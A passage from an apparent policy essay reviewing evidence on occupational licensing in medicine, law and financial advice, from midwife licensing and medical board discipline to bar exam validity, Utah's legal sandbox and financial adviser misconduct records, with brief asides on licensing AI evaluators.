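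In *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, Clay, Miller and colleagues measured how exposed each American county was to medical school closures, using its distance from the closing schools and the number of doctors those schools had produced. Closures within 300 miles reduced doctors per head by 4%, yet infant deaths fell by 8% and other deaths by 4%. Apparently some of the missing doctors had been doing more harm than good. These averages don't show whether Black patients, who lost doctors that white hospitals and practices would not replace, gained as much as everyone else.

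Anderson and colleagues' study of midwives is the strongest of the group. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require a licence for midwives. The study used death records from before and after the change in 18 of them. It compared each state's trend with trends in states that had not yet changed their law, and found that licensing cut deaths in childbirth by 7% to 8%. If midwives attended about 40% of births, as one estimate for the years before the First World War suggests, deaths among their own patients would have fallen by about 18%.

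The researchers also checked whether hygiene had been improving anyway in the states that passed these laws. If it had, deaths from blood poisoning and tetanus unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but they did not. The researchers separately compared cities, some of which licensed midwives before their states did, and found a similar result of 6.7% after allowing for each city's own trend. Deaths among non-white infants, whose mothers relied on midwives more than white mothers did, fell by nearly 10%.

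The requirements varied widely. California required a midwifery school diploma and a passing exam grade. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, intelligence and cleanliness, and on whether they had a reputation for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong. The average effect therefore shows what happened when states first imposed any standard on an unregulated and dangerous job, not that a long course was necessary. Making an existing standard stricter may achieve less. In a study of dentistry that Anderson and colleagues cite, Air Force recruits who grew up in states with the strictest licensing had no better teeth than other recruits, though basic dental work cost more in those states.

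The midwifery laws also had self-interested supporters. Doctors campaigned for them, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, yet studies at the time found that mothers died more often in the care of doctors than of trained midwives. Doctors carried infections from their other patients and used forceps too readily. The laws saved lives even though many of their supporters were trying to remove competitors.

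Modern researchers can test the narrower question of whether the exam itself has predictive validity, meaning that its scores forecast later performance on the job. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania in which the patients were treated by doctors who had trained abroad. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and differences between hospitals, they found that a score 20 points higher on the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing exam was associated with a death rate about 4% lower. In Canada, Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who had taken a test with actors playing patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication later received 38% more complaints that regulators judged valid.

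Both studies cover only people who passed and went on to practise. They show that the exams measure something relevant, but not that the pass mark is in the right place or that the people who failed would have been dangerous. Even so, few professions have this much evidence for their entry tests, and medicine has it because there are records of what happened to patients.

### Policing doctors after they qualify

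Licensing boards are also supposed to remove bad practitioners. A complaint usually goes first to the board's staff, who decide whether it describes something the board can punish. If it does, an investigator collects the records and a doctor in the same field reviews the care. The board's lawyers then often offer a settlement, such as a reprimand or probation. If the doctor refuses, the board or an administrative judge holds a hearing, and the doctor can challenge the outcome in court.

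Few doctors receive a serious penalty. The consumer group Public Citizen counted about three serious actions per 1,000 doctors in 2011, including lost licences, suspensions and restrictions. Using a different database for 2017 to 2019, it found that even Kentucky, the state with the highest rate, took only a little over two per 1,000 doctors a year. A low rate alone does not prove leniency, but rates differ several-fold between states, and the quality of doctors is unlikely to differ that much.

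The case of the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch shows how slow medical discipline can be. Duntsch operated on 37 patients around Dallas between 2011 and 2013. In *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (2018), for ProPublica, Laura Beil reports that 33 of them were injured during or after surgery and that two died. One hospital let Duntsch resign and did not report him to the national database that other hospitals check. In the summer of 2012, a surgeon who had repaired some of the damage complained to the Texas Medical Board. The board did not suspend Duntsch's licence until June 2013, and he operated on more patients in the meantime. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring an elderly patient, and he was sentenced to life in prison.

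Irvin Zeitler, the board's chairman at the time, defended its pace on the grounds that complications are common in neurosurgery and the board wanted to see a pattern of injury before suspending a surgeon. This caution was reasonable, because surgeons would avoid difficult cases if the board suspended everyone who had a bad result. But waiting for a pattern means that several patients are injured before the board acts. The hospital had better information than the board and had let Duntsch leave quietly.

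### What an observer saw at board meetings

Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, spent several years attending licensing board meetings in Tennessee, and described them in *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She found that the board members were mostly conscientious people who believed they were protecting the public, although as an antitrust scholar she had expected to find a cartel conspiring to restrict competition. Many members also belonged to their profession's association. They often said that they "changed hats" when they sat on the board, but Allensworth told the Institute for Justice in February 2025 that they rarely managed to do so.

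Staff at Tennessee's board for drug and alcohol counsellors, for example, proposed a small cut in the entry requirements that would have left the relevant training intact. Board members objected that it would hurt counsellors' pay and make the job less professional. Tennessee then had about 400 of these counsellors and about 70,000 people with an opioid use disorder. The supervised experience required of new counsellors had already risen from 1,500 hours to 3,000 and then to 6,000, about as long as a three-year medical residency.

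Allensworth also read a year of disciplinary decisions from a group of boards, and told the Hoover Institution (2026) that some were ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on a customer's complaint about a licence holder. Competitors usually made the complaints about unlicensed work. In one case, the board for alarm installers fined a handyman $1,000 for installing a discount-store camera system for a neighbour, although its staff had urged leniency.

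Part of that gap may exist simply because it is easy to prove that someone has no licence, whereas a complaint about bad work may need records, witnesses and an expert. But difficulty of proof can't account for what Allensworth saw at the medical board, where doctors who had traded drugs for sex or abused patients received second, third and even fifth chances. Some kept their licences after a criminal conviction. Members reasoned that the state had too few doctors and that it would be wasteful to lose someone with $1.5 million worth of training. They did not seem to worry about the shortage when they discussed entry requirements. They also assumed that a doctor with a disciplinary record would struggle to find work, but such doctors often moved to jobs treating poorer patients who had less choice.

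A better defence of the boards is that they lack resources. Members are volunteers with full-time jobs, and trials are expensive. Tennessee's medical board met for two days every two months and heard trials on only one of those days, so a five-day trial took eight months. The most such a board can achieve may be a settlement that lets a doctor keep practising under supervision. Doctors also argue that only other doctors can tell a mistake from bad luck.

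That last argument justifies having some doctors on a board, but not a majority. In Britain, at least half of the people who decide on doctors' licences are not doctors, and they receive pay and training for the work. Allensworth compared disciplinary outcomes there with Tennessee's and judged the British ones more reasonable, but warned that the health systems differ too much for a clean comparison. American boards usually include one or two members of the public, who seldom have any training in regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that about 85% of the more than 1,700 American licensing boards must by law have a majority of licence holders, and Allensworth describes such boards as "born captured".

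### The North Carolina dentists

The Supreme Court considered the problem in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by the state's dentists. The other two were a dental hygienist and a member of the public.

Dentists in the state began offering teeth whitening in the 1990s. According to the Court's opinion, eight of the ten people who served on the board during the events of the case had earned substantial fees from whitening. By about 2003, salons and kiosks in shopping malls were whitening teeth for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about any danger to customers. The board then sent at least 47 official letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop, on the grounds that they were practising dentistry without a licence. It also persuaded the state's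 cosmetology board to issue similar warnings and wrote to mall managers suggesting that they evict the kiosks. Non-dentists left the market.

Private dentists who agreed to drive out the kiosks would have broken federal antitrust law, but a state legislature may restrict competition. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, brought a case against the board, the board claimed the state's immunity.

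The Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. A board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises the board. Nobody in North Carolina's government had reviewed the letters. At a minimum, the supervisor must examine the substance of a decision and not just the procedure, have the power to veto or change it, and not be active in the market. It is not enough that the state could have stepped in. The dissenting justices argued that the board was a state agency, and that states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since the nineteenth century.

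A state could comply by appointing a majority of outsiders to its boards, making the boards purely advisory, or having an official review their decisions. Some states chose review, including Oklahoma, where the governor ordered boards in 2015 to submit certain actions to the attorney general, and Mississippi, which in 2017 created a commission of three senior elected officials to approve new board rules. The Cato Institute found that no state had reduced dentists' control of its dental board since the ruling, and that Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota had added seats for people with conflicts of interest. In eight states, the governor still had to choose dental board members from a dental association's list.

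The ruling has had some effect. Allensworth watched board lawyers stop members from acting by reminding them of the case. But it doesn't apply to restrictions that the legislature enacts, even when a board has lobbied for them, as with the 6,000 hours for drug counsellors. The same rule would apply to a state board of practising AI auditors. If the board ordered an unregistered rival to stop work and no state official reviewed the order, its members could be liable under antitrust law.

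### Other ways into medical work

States have recently begun to relax some of medicine's entry rules. A doctor who trained abroad normally has to repeat residency, which is several years of hospital training, before getting a full American licence. In 2023 Tennessee became the first state to let experienced foreign-trained doctors skip this repeat training. They must still pass the US exams, but can then work under supervision in a teaching hospital and qualify for a full licence after two years. More than a dozen states have since passed similar laws. These laws replace a fixed period of training with direct observation of the doctor's work, and they are too new for anyone to know how patients have fared.

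*Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) finds that caps on places in medical schools and residencies continue to ration entry to the profession. For doctors who train in the United States, these caps are now a tighter limit than the licence itself. Patients increasingly see nurse practitioners instead of doctors. These nurses have advanced training and can diagnose and prescribe, and their numbers have grown much faster than doctors' have. More than half of the states now let them practise without a doctor's supervision.

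The evidence so far suggests that letting nurses practise with fewer restrictions is safe for routine care. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Kleiner and others, which found that barring nurse practitioners from prescribing certain drugs raised the price of children's check-ups and made no difference to infant deaths. Another study found that when states required doctors to supervise nurse-midwives, babies were no healthier and mothers had more caesareans. Neither study provides much evidence about rare or complicated illnesses, where a doctor's longer training should matter most.

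A new licence can also let more people enter an occupation when the work was previously prohibited. Some states have created a licence for midwives who are not nurses. Kiser used birth records from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% in those states, with little sign of change in the health of mothers or babies.

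## Law: the bar exam, accredited schools and the ban on unlicensed practice

In most American states, the legal profession has no equivalent of the nurse practitioner. A tenant facing eviction can hire a lawyer or go to court alone, and a neighbour who tells the tenant which defence to raise may be breaking the law. To become a lawyer, a person normally has to earn a degree from an accredited law school, pass the bar exam, and get approval from officials who investigate applicants' character.

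### Who controls entry

Each state's highest court decides who may practise law there, with help from an admissions agency, according to the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE, 2026), a non-profit that writes exam material for nearly every state. Most courts rely on a council of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national society of lawyers, to judge law schools. The ABA Journal describes the council as separate from the rest of the association, and notes that it is the only law school accreditor the federal Department of Education recognises. Most states don't let graduates of schools the council hasn't approved sit the bar exam, though California does.

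The character review looks at criminal convictions, unpaid debts, cheating at university and similar matters. Wisconsin admits some graduates without an exam, but even they must undergo the review, according to the Wisconsin Board of Bar Examiners. Leslie Levin, Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman used the files of Connecticut lawyers admitted around 1990 to test how well such information predicts misconduct. Some entries were associated with a higher risk of later discipline, but the risk was still so low that refusing those applicants would have excluded far more good lawyers than bad ones.

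### How a cut score works

Most states have used the Uniform Bar Examination, which a new exam will replace by 2028. Half of the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical tasks. Examiners adjust the multiple-choice score for the difficulty of that session's questions, convert the written marks to the same scale, and add the two for a total out of 400. Each state sets its own pass mark, or cut score. Minnesota has used 260, New York 266 and Texas 270, so a candidate with 265 could qualify in Minnesota but not in New York or Texas.

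Moving the cut score affects groups of candidates differently. Suppose one group averages 285 and another 265, and scores in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25. With a cut score of 270, about 73% of the first group and 42% of the second pass. Lowering it to 260 raises those rates to 84% and 58%. The number who pass rises by 16% in the first group and 38% in the second, because more of the second group scored between 260 and 270.

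Bar exam pass rates differ widely by race. According to ABA figures, 88% of white candidates who first took the exam in 2020 passed, compared with 80% of Asian, 76% of Hispanic and 66% of Black candidates. Some who fail will pass later, but waiting is expensive. The exam takes place only twice a year, and Christopher (2023) points out that most candidates are deeply in debt while they study for it.

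FindLaw reports that five states lowered their passing scores for the bar exam in 2023, and that pass rates then rose in Utah, Idaho, Pennsylvania and Arizona. Washington State lowered its score by six points in December 2025 and applied the change to past exams. *Wash. Justices Retroactively Lower Bar Exam's Passing Score* (Adlin, 2025) reports that this made more than a hundred people who had narrowly failed eligible to practise. Nobody had gathered new evidence about how they would treat clients.

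States sometimes try to find the right passing score by asking a panel of lawyers to judge sample answers. California did this in 2017, when its passing score was 1,440 out of 2,000, one of the highest in the country. The panel's judgements implied a score of 1,439. The state's supreme court kept the score at 1,440, then lowered it to 1,390 in 2020. Such panels can identify which answers seem good enough to practising lawyers, but they have no data on whether clients of people who scored 1,400 fare worse than clients of people who scored 1,450.

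### Whether the exam predicts good work

Researchers have mostly studied whether bar exam results predict later discipline. Jeffrey Kinsler found that Tennessee lawyers who needed more attempts to pass were more likely to be disciplined, especially early in their careers. Robert Anderson and Derek Muller concluded that California lawyers with low scores were also more likely to be disciplined, and predicted that lowering the passing score would lead to more misconduct. However, they had to estimate scores because the state had not released individual ones.

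Neither result shows that the exam protects anyone. Lawyers with low scores may be more likely to work alone, where no colleagues watch how they handle clients' money and where regulators find more of the misconduct. Regulators also discipline lawyers mostly for theft, neglect and dishonesty, which a test of legal knowledge is unlikely to detect. They rarely discipline a lawyer for giving poor advice in good faith.

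*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) uses a better comparison. In the 1980s, four states stopped automatically admitting graduates of certain law schools and required everyone to pass the exam. For their first ten years, lawyers who had entered without the exam received public sanctions at about the same rate as those who had passed it. Small differences then appeared, and after twenty years they were larger but still modest.

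Both sides can use this result. If the exam kept out people who were unready to practise, the difference should have shown up early, when new lawyers know least. But many lawyers don't run their own practices until later, so the opportunity for serious misconduct may come later too. Either way, the effect is small for a test that delays or ends so many careers.

Wisconsin still admits graduates of its two law schools without an exam if they have taken the required courses and earned adequate grades. Wisconsin lawyers receive client complaints about as often as lawyers elsewhere, and the state charges its lawyers with misconduct less often than most states do, though the lower charge rate could reflect lenient enforcement. The arrangement depends on two established schools that the state's court knows well, so it offers little support for exempting graduates from the exam regardless of which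 school they attended.

There is less evidence about skill. In *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test*, Jason Scott, Stephen Goggin and colleagues compared Nevada lawyers' exam scores with ratings of their work by supervisors, colleagues and judges, and found little relationship. The study could include only people who had passed, which tends to weaken any correlation, and the lawyers' colleagues may have rated them generously. Law also has no equivalent of the death records that researchers used to test medicine's exam. One side always loses a lawsuit, so a lawyer's losses are a poor measure of skill unless researchers know how strong each case was.

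### Price-fixing, accreditation and exam difficulty

Lawyers have sometimes used their control of the profession to raise their incomes. Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb were buying a house in Virginia in 1971 and needed someone to check the seller's title, which only a lawyer could legally do. The lawyer they approached quoted the local bar association's minimum fee, 1% of the property's value. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less. The Virginia State Bar had warned lawyers that regularly undercutting the minimum could be misconduct.

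In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a minimum fee schedule for lawyers was price-fixing and that the professions were not exempt from antitrust law. Licensing had made the fee schedule powerful because buyers had nobody but licensed lawyers to turn to.

The ruling did much less to open the profession to newcomers. Edward Ronwin failed Arizona's exam in 1974 and sued the examiners, claiming that they had set the pass mark to limit the number of new lawyers. He lost in *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984) because Arizona's supreme court made the final admission decisions and was immune from antitrust law. The case differs from that of the North Carolina dental board, whose letters no state official had reviewed.

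In 1995 the Justice Department accused the American Bar Association of letting law professors and deans run its accreditation process in their own interests. Inspectors compared a school's salaries with those at similar schools and pressed it to pay more. The rules also limited teaching hours, barred for-profit schools and stopped accredited schools from accepting credits earned at unaccredited ones. Each of these requirements may have helped quality, but together they made law school more expensive and law professors' jobs more comfortable.

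The ABA settled without admitting wrongdoing. Under the ten-year settlement, it agreed to stop collecting salary data, drop its ban on profit-making schools and limit the share of legal academics on its accrediting bodies. In 2006 it acknowledged breaking some of the terms and paid $185,000 towards the government's costs. Most states continued to require ABA approval.

Mario Pagliero tested whether bar exam standards serve the public or lawyers. Using differences between states, Pagliero estimated that a 1% increase in exam difficulty raised starting salaries by about 1.7%. Harder exams could raise salaries by selecting better lawyers, but Pagliero also modelled the standards that boards would choose to maximise either the public's welfare or lawyers' earnings, and found that the actual standards fitted the earnings aim better. In a later paper, Pagliero found that exams became harder when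 more people were trying to enter the profession, which should not happen if the standard is meant only to measure competence.

This is stronger evidence than anecdotes about greedy lawyers, but it depends on the model and doesn't show what examiners intended. For example, examiners who compare candidates with one another might mark more harshly in a year with many candidates without realizing it.

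### The ban on unauthorised practice

The profession also had to decide which tasks counted as practising law. In the nineteenth century, restrictions mainly covered appearing in court, and non-lawyers could draft contracts or advise on property. Banks and title companies then took a growing share of that work. New York lawyers set up a committee on unauthorised practice in 1914, and the ABA formed one in 1930. During the Depression, local bar associations took many competitors to court, and judges extended the ban to cover giving legal advice and drafting documents.

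The definitions of legal practice remain vague, and some effectively cover whatever lawyers customarily do. Deborah Rhode surveyed the enforcement committees and found that only about 2% of the matters they handled in 1979 came from customers and involved a specific injury. Allensworth saw a similar pattern at Tennessee's licensing boards decades later.

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received little or no legal help with 92% of their substantial civil problems. Ending the ban on unlicensed practice would not fix all of this, since many of these people couldn't pay a cheaper adviser either. But the ban also applies to free help. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers in New York, including a pastor in the Bronx, to help people sued by debt collectors fill in a court form. A federal judge blocked the state from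 prosecuting the volunteers in 2022, but in 2025 an appeals court set that order aside and sent the case back.

If a licence for AI evaluators covered advice as well as testing, it could likewise stop an unlicensed researcher from explaining a known jailbreak to a worried customer.

### Letting other people do the work

Utah tried another approach in 2020 with a regulatory sandbox, a pilot scheme in which a regulator suspends some rules for approved providers and monitors the effects. Austin Lawyer's *Bending the Rules* describes it as a seven-year programme. Firms owned by non-lawyers can apply, as can services that offer legal help from trained non-lawyers or software. Providers must report data on complaints and results.

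Few customers have complained. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) quotes a study that counted 11 complaints by June 2022, or about one for every 2,100 services. IAALS, a Denver research institute that supports such reforms, reports in its *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* that there had been 14 complaints in more than 76,000 services by January 2024. Nine of the complaints involved one of the harms that Utah tracks, or about one for every 8,400 services. Three audits of service quality found no substantial harm.

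The complaint figures are weaker evidence than the audits. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists as one harm a customer's failure to exercise a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, but customers who don't know they had the right won't complain about losing it. A danger that an AI evaluator missed could go unnoticed in the same way, so a sandbox for new evaluators would need auditors to repeat a sample of the tests.

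The sandbox has not replaced lawyers either. By IAALS's count, the share of sandbox services delivered with lawyers' involvement rose from 72% to 79%. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation listed seven providers in 2026, down from nearly 40 in mid-2022. The state had tightened the conditions for taking part, and IAALS also mentions high entry costs and complexity. Arizona went further in 2020 by permanently ending its ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms, and by 2025 it had licensed more than 100 firms with non-lawyer owners.

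From 2015, Washington State licensed "legal technicians" to help with divorce and child custody without a law degree, but they needed special courses, exams and, at first, 3,000 hours of supervised work. Fewer than 50 were active when the state's supreme court voted to end the programme in 2020, citing its cost and the low interest. LexBlog's *Utah took the plunge* (2020) contrasts that narrow pilot with Utah's more open one. Ontario's regulator began licensing paralegals in 2008 to handle small claims, traffic offences and some tribunal cases, and about 10,000 people now hold the licence. Paralegals there already had an established trade, and many qualified through grandfathering, whereas Washington was trying to create a new trade with entry requirements that few people thought worth meeting.

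England and Wales have a narrower ban than the United States. The law reserves six activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation and preparing certain property documents. Anyone can charge for other legal advice or for writing a will. Researchers can therefore compare lawyers and non-lawyers doing the same work. Richard Moorhead, Alan Paterson and Avrom Sherr did so in 2003 for legal aid cases on matters such as welfare benefits and debt. They had experts review case files and sent in people posing as clients. The non-lawyers generally did better work than the solicitors, though they spent longer on each case and cost more. Many specialised in one area, and experience in that area apparently mattered more than a general qualification.

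The Legal Services Act 2007 then allowed non-lawyers to own law firms and placed the profession's regulators under a board with a non-lawyer majority. Prices were still hard to compare in 2016, when the Competition and Markets Authority found that few firms published them. Making regulators more independent of the profession also did not ensure that they protected clients. About £60 million of clients' money went missing at the law firm Axiom Ince, which closed in 2023, and a review for the board found that the solicitors' regulator had failed to act effectively.

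### Changes to entry since 2025

California wanted a cheaper exam that candidates could take remotely, so in February 2025 it replaced NCBE's multiple-choice questions with its own. The software froze or crashed for many candidates. Echelman (2026), in *Audit*, reports that some could at one point see others' answers, and that state auditors found the State Bar had missed warning signs. The State Bar disclosed that a contractor had used AI to help write 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions. To compensate candidates, the state's supreme court approved a lower raw passing score than the State Bar's testing expert had recommended. The initial pass rate was 56%, up from 34% a year earlier. The company that ran the exam has agreed to pay candidates $1.35 million, according to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*.

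NCBE's own replacement, the NextGen exam, began in July 2026. It tests legal knowledge as well as skills such as legal research, negotiation and advising clients, and 52 jurisdictions plan to adopt it by July 2028. In the first session, 2,640 people completed it, but 647 in Washington State could not because of a failure at the venue, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). The new tasks look more like a lawyer's job than the old ones did, but nobody knows yet whether the scores predict performance any better.

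Washington's supreme court offered many of the affected candidates admission without the exam. It excluded people who had previously failed a bar exam and some disabled candidates who had tested in poor conditions, according to a petition on their behalf, *Diploma Privilege Without Distinction* (2026). The Washington State Bar Association (2026) asked the court to treat everyone equally, but the court refused. Hill (2026) reports in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* that another 171 people took a make-up exam. Researchers may eventually be able to compare the two groups' careers, though the candidates chose their group.

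The same court had already decided in 2024 to let people qualify through supervised work. A task force had called the exam "at best minimally effective" at ensuring competence, according to AllSides' *Why passing the bar exam will no longer be a requirement* (2024). Under that plan, a law graduate could qualify by working under a lawyer for six months and taking three courses. Oregon opened a similar route in 2024. Its candidates complete 675 hours of supervised legal work, and state examiners grade their portfolios, which include writing samples and records of client meetings and negotiations. Supervised routes test people on real work, but each candidate must find a lawyer willing to supervise them, which is easier for well-connected graduates.

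An exam avoids that kind of favouritism only if the people running it are honest. An Arkansas bar official allegedly moved points from some candidates to others (Reason, *Arkansas Bar Official Allegedly Transferred Points from Some Bar Examinees to Others*, 2026). The state's supreme court has since found that 82 people, including the chief justice's son and other relatives of court members, should not have passed between 2020 and 2024 (Hill, *Arkansas finds 82 who shouldn't have passed the bar*, 2026).

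Other states are reconsidering accreditation. In January 2026 Texas became the first to stop relying on the ABA's council, and its supreme court will approve law schools itself. The Federal Trade Commission supported the change and called the ABA a monopoly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Supreme Court Takes Over Law School Accreditation From ABA* (2026). Florida, Ohio and Tennessee were considering similar steps at the time. Politics played a part as well as concerns about competition, since the Trump administration had attacked the council's diversity standard. Texas has promised "simple, objective, and ideologically neutral criteria", as quoted in KERA News' *Texas becomes first state to end American Bar Association oversight* (2026). Purdue Global, an online law school without ABA approval, hopes to benefit.

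Washington and Texas are therefore loosening different controls. Washington's new routes give more weight to legal education and supervised work because its court has less faith in the exam. If Texas admits graduates of a wider range of schools, it will depend more on the exam to identify those who learned too little.

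## Financial advice: exams, public records and repeat offenders

American financial advisers also have to pass exams, but the public can look up much of what goes wrong after they qualify. BrokerCheck, a free website, lists customer complaints, regulators' penalties and some dismissals for most advisers. Patients cannot search medicine's nearest equivalent, the database to which Christopher Duntsch's hospital failed to report him. BrokerCheck also shows where each adviser has worked, so researchers can follow more than a million people and see who offended, who lost a job and who found another.

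### How advisers qualify, and how they earn

A broker buys and sells investments for customers, while an investment adviser sells advice. Many people do both. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) reports that about 84% of the investment advisers registered with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were also brokers. Brokers answer mainly to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that gets its powers from Congress and its money from fees and fines on the firms it regulates. State insurance departments oversee people who sell annuities and other insurance products.

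Most states require a broker to pass the Series 63 exam on state securities law. Passing the Series 7 exam allows a broker to sell most kinds of securities, and most people who give investment advice have passed the Series 65 or 66. None of these exams requires a degree, so qualifying costs far less than it does in law or medicine.

Brokers who know the rules can still be tempted to ignore them. Suppose a retired teacher has $100,000 to invest, and a broker could make a respectable case for either an annuity or a cheap index fund. The annuity would pay the broker a 6% commission and the fund almost nothing, so recommending the annuity would earn the broker about $6,000 more. An exam can test whether the broker knows that an investment must suit the customer, but not what the broker will recommend when $6,000 depends on it.

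Customers' complaints suggest that such conflicts of interest cause more harm than ignorance. Egan and colleagues analysed the text of about 117,000 disputes and regulatory actions. A quarter of the allegations concerned unsuitable investments, and a third concerned false statements or the omission of important facts. Many involved variable annuities, which critics have often attacked for high fees and hidden charges. The median settlement was $40,000. Complaints can't prove advisers' motives, but most of these were about what advisers chose to sell and how they described it.

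### Who offends, and what happens to them

Egan and colleagues used the BrokerCheck records of about 1.2 million people who worked as advisers between 2005 and 2015. The site has 23 categories of disclosure, some of which, such as personal bankruptcy, need not involve wrongdoing. The researchers counted six as misconduct, covering complaints that ended in a payment to the customer, final rulings by regulators and courts, and departures from a firm after allegations.

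About 7% of advisers had at least one such entry, and about 0.6% received a new one each year. Of the registered advisers with a record, 27% had two or more entries. Chance can't explain that many repeat cases. Advisers stayed in the data for an average of 3.6 years after their first offence, so if misconduct were random, the probability of another would be 1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6, or about 2%.

Advisers with a record were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, even in comparisons within the same firm, county and year. The risk was 11% in the year after an offence and still 1.5% nine years later. One scandal can produce complaints over two or three years, which may inflate the first figure but would barely affect the second. Roughly 1% of doctors face a malpractice case each year, but more than half face one eventually, so a single case is weak evidence about a doctor. Misconduct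 among advisers, by contrast, is concentrated in a small group, so a past offence is a useful warning.

Employers did react to misconduct, but the industry as a whole reacted much less. Egan and colleagues' figures for the following year were:

| Outcome | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| Moved to another firm | 21% | 10% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

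Of the financial advisers who left their firms after misconduct, 44% had another job in the industry within a year, compared with 52% of other advisers who left. Advisers whose misconduct led to larger payouts to customers were more likely to lose their jobs and found it harder to get new ones.

The firms that hired offenders tended to pay less and to already employ more people with records. They were also less likely to dismiss someone for a new offence. At Oppenheimer & Co., almost one in five advisers had a record in 2015, compared with roughly one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Oppenheimer said it had since changed its senior leadership and many of its advisers.

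Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary savers, and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms in effect specialise in customers who don't know the public records exist or can't interpret them, while other firms use their clean records to attract people who check. They acknowledge that this evidence isn't conclusive.

Repeat offending can therefore remain common even when advisers are licensed and their records are public. FINRA suspended or barred about 700 people in 2015, although the average misconduct rate implies nearly 4,000 advisers with new offences each year. For the rest, it relied largely on employers and customers to act on what they read. The record may still have prevented a lot of harm, but nobody can tell, because there is no similar group of advisers whose offences stayed secret to compare them with.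 Disclosure protects people only if the person choosing the adviser reads the record and wants an honest adviser. An AI developer could easily read an evaluator's record, but a developer that wanted an easy test might use it to find an evaluator known for missing problems.

### What happened when an exam covered less ethics

The content of an exam can affect behaviour, though, as a change to the Series 66 showed. Until the end of 2009, 80% of its questions covered rules and ethics, and 20% covered technical material such as the features of different investments. In January 2010 the split became 50–50, because some people in the industry wanted more technical training.

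Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. If six in every thousand advisers would otherwise commit misconduct in a year, that is one or two fewer per thousand. This is a worthwhile gain from changing some exam questions, but most of the misconduct remains.

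Walsh reports in *Can ethics be taught?*, an article from MIT's business school, that the gap also appeared for fraud and theft, which advisers hardly need an exam to recognise as wrong. Better knowledge of the technical rules therefore probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam affected what advisers regarded as acceptable conduct. Advisers who had passed the older version were also more likely to leave firms caught up in scandals, and their departures helped predict which firms would have a scandal next.

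The exam's effect was strongest among the least experienced. One of the researchers describes it as "priming" people before they have formed habits (Sutherland 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*). The exam had little or no effect on those who had already offended as brokers, and Walsh adds that it often had none at firms where misconduct was common. An ethics exam therefore seems to help least with the people and firms that do the most damage.

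The pass mark also rose from 71% to 75% on the day the content changed, according to Pass the Test's *Higher Passing Scores Required on the 65 and 66 exams!* (2009). A higher pass mark should, if anything, have improved the later group, so it probably doesn't explain their worse conduct. But the exam-coaching company was urging customers to sit the exam before the deadline, and people who hurry may differ from those who wait. Kowaleski and colleagues judged that differences in who chose to qualify did not explain their result. Their study didn't examine whether the extra technical questions led to better investment advice, so the newer exam may have had benefits that the study did not measure.

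### Deleting a complaint

Brokers can ask to have a customer's complaint expunged, or deleted from both BrokerCheck and the regulators' own database. There is good reason to allow this, because BrokerCheck includes allegations that nobody has verified, and an innocent broker can lose a job over a false one. Under FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information*, arbitrators may recommend deletion only if the allegation is false, clearly wrong or factually impossible, or if the broker was not involved. A court must then confirm the decision.

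Arbitrators used to grant most requests to delete complaints. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, found 6,660 requests from 2007 to 2016, equivalent to about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had made. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. The brokers who won were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which suggests that the deleted complaints were not mostly baseless.

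Deletion may encourage further misconduct, because FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely and a deleted offence no longer counts. Honigsberg and Jacob tested this using the randomness in how arbitrators were selected. A computer generated a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and the two sides struck out names and ranked the rest. Some lists happened to contain arbitrators who were more lenient, which made a broker more likely to win for reasons unrelated to the broker's conduct.

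The researchers compared cases with lenient and strict lists and estimated that winning led to an average of 0.31 more years with an allegation against the broker, including allegations that arbitrators later deleted. Winners were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm. Much of the increase in allegations came from ones that were later expunged. Some of those may have been false, so the increase is weaker evidence of harm to customers than an increase in proven offences would be.

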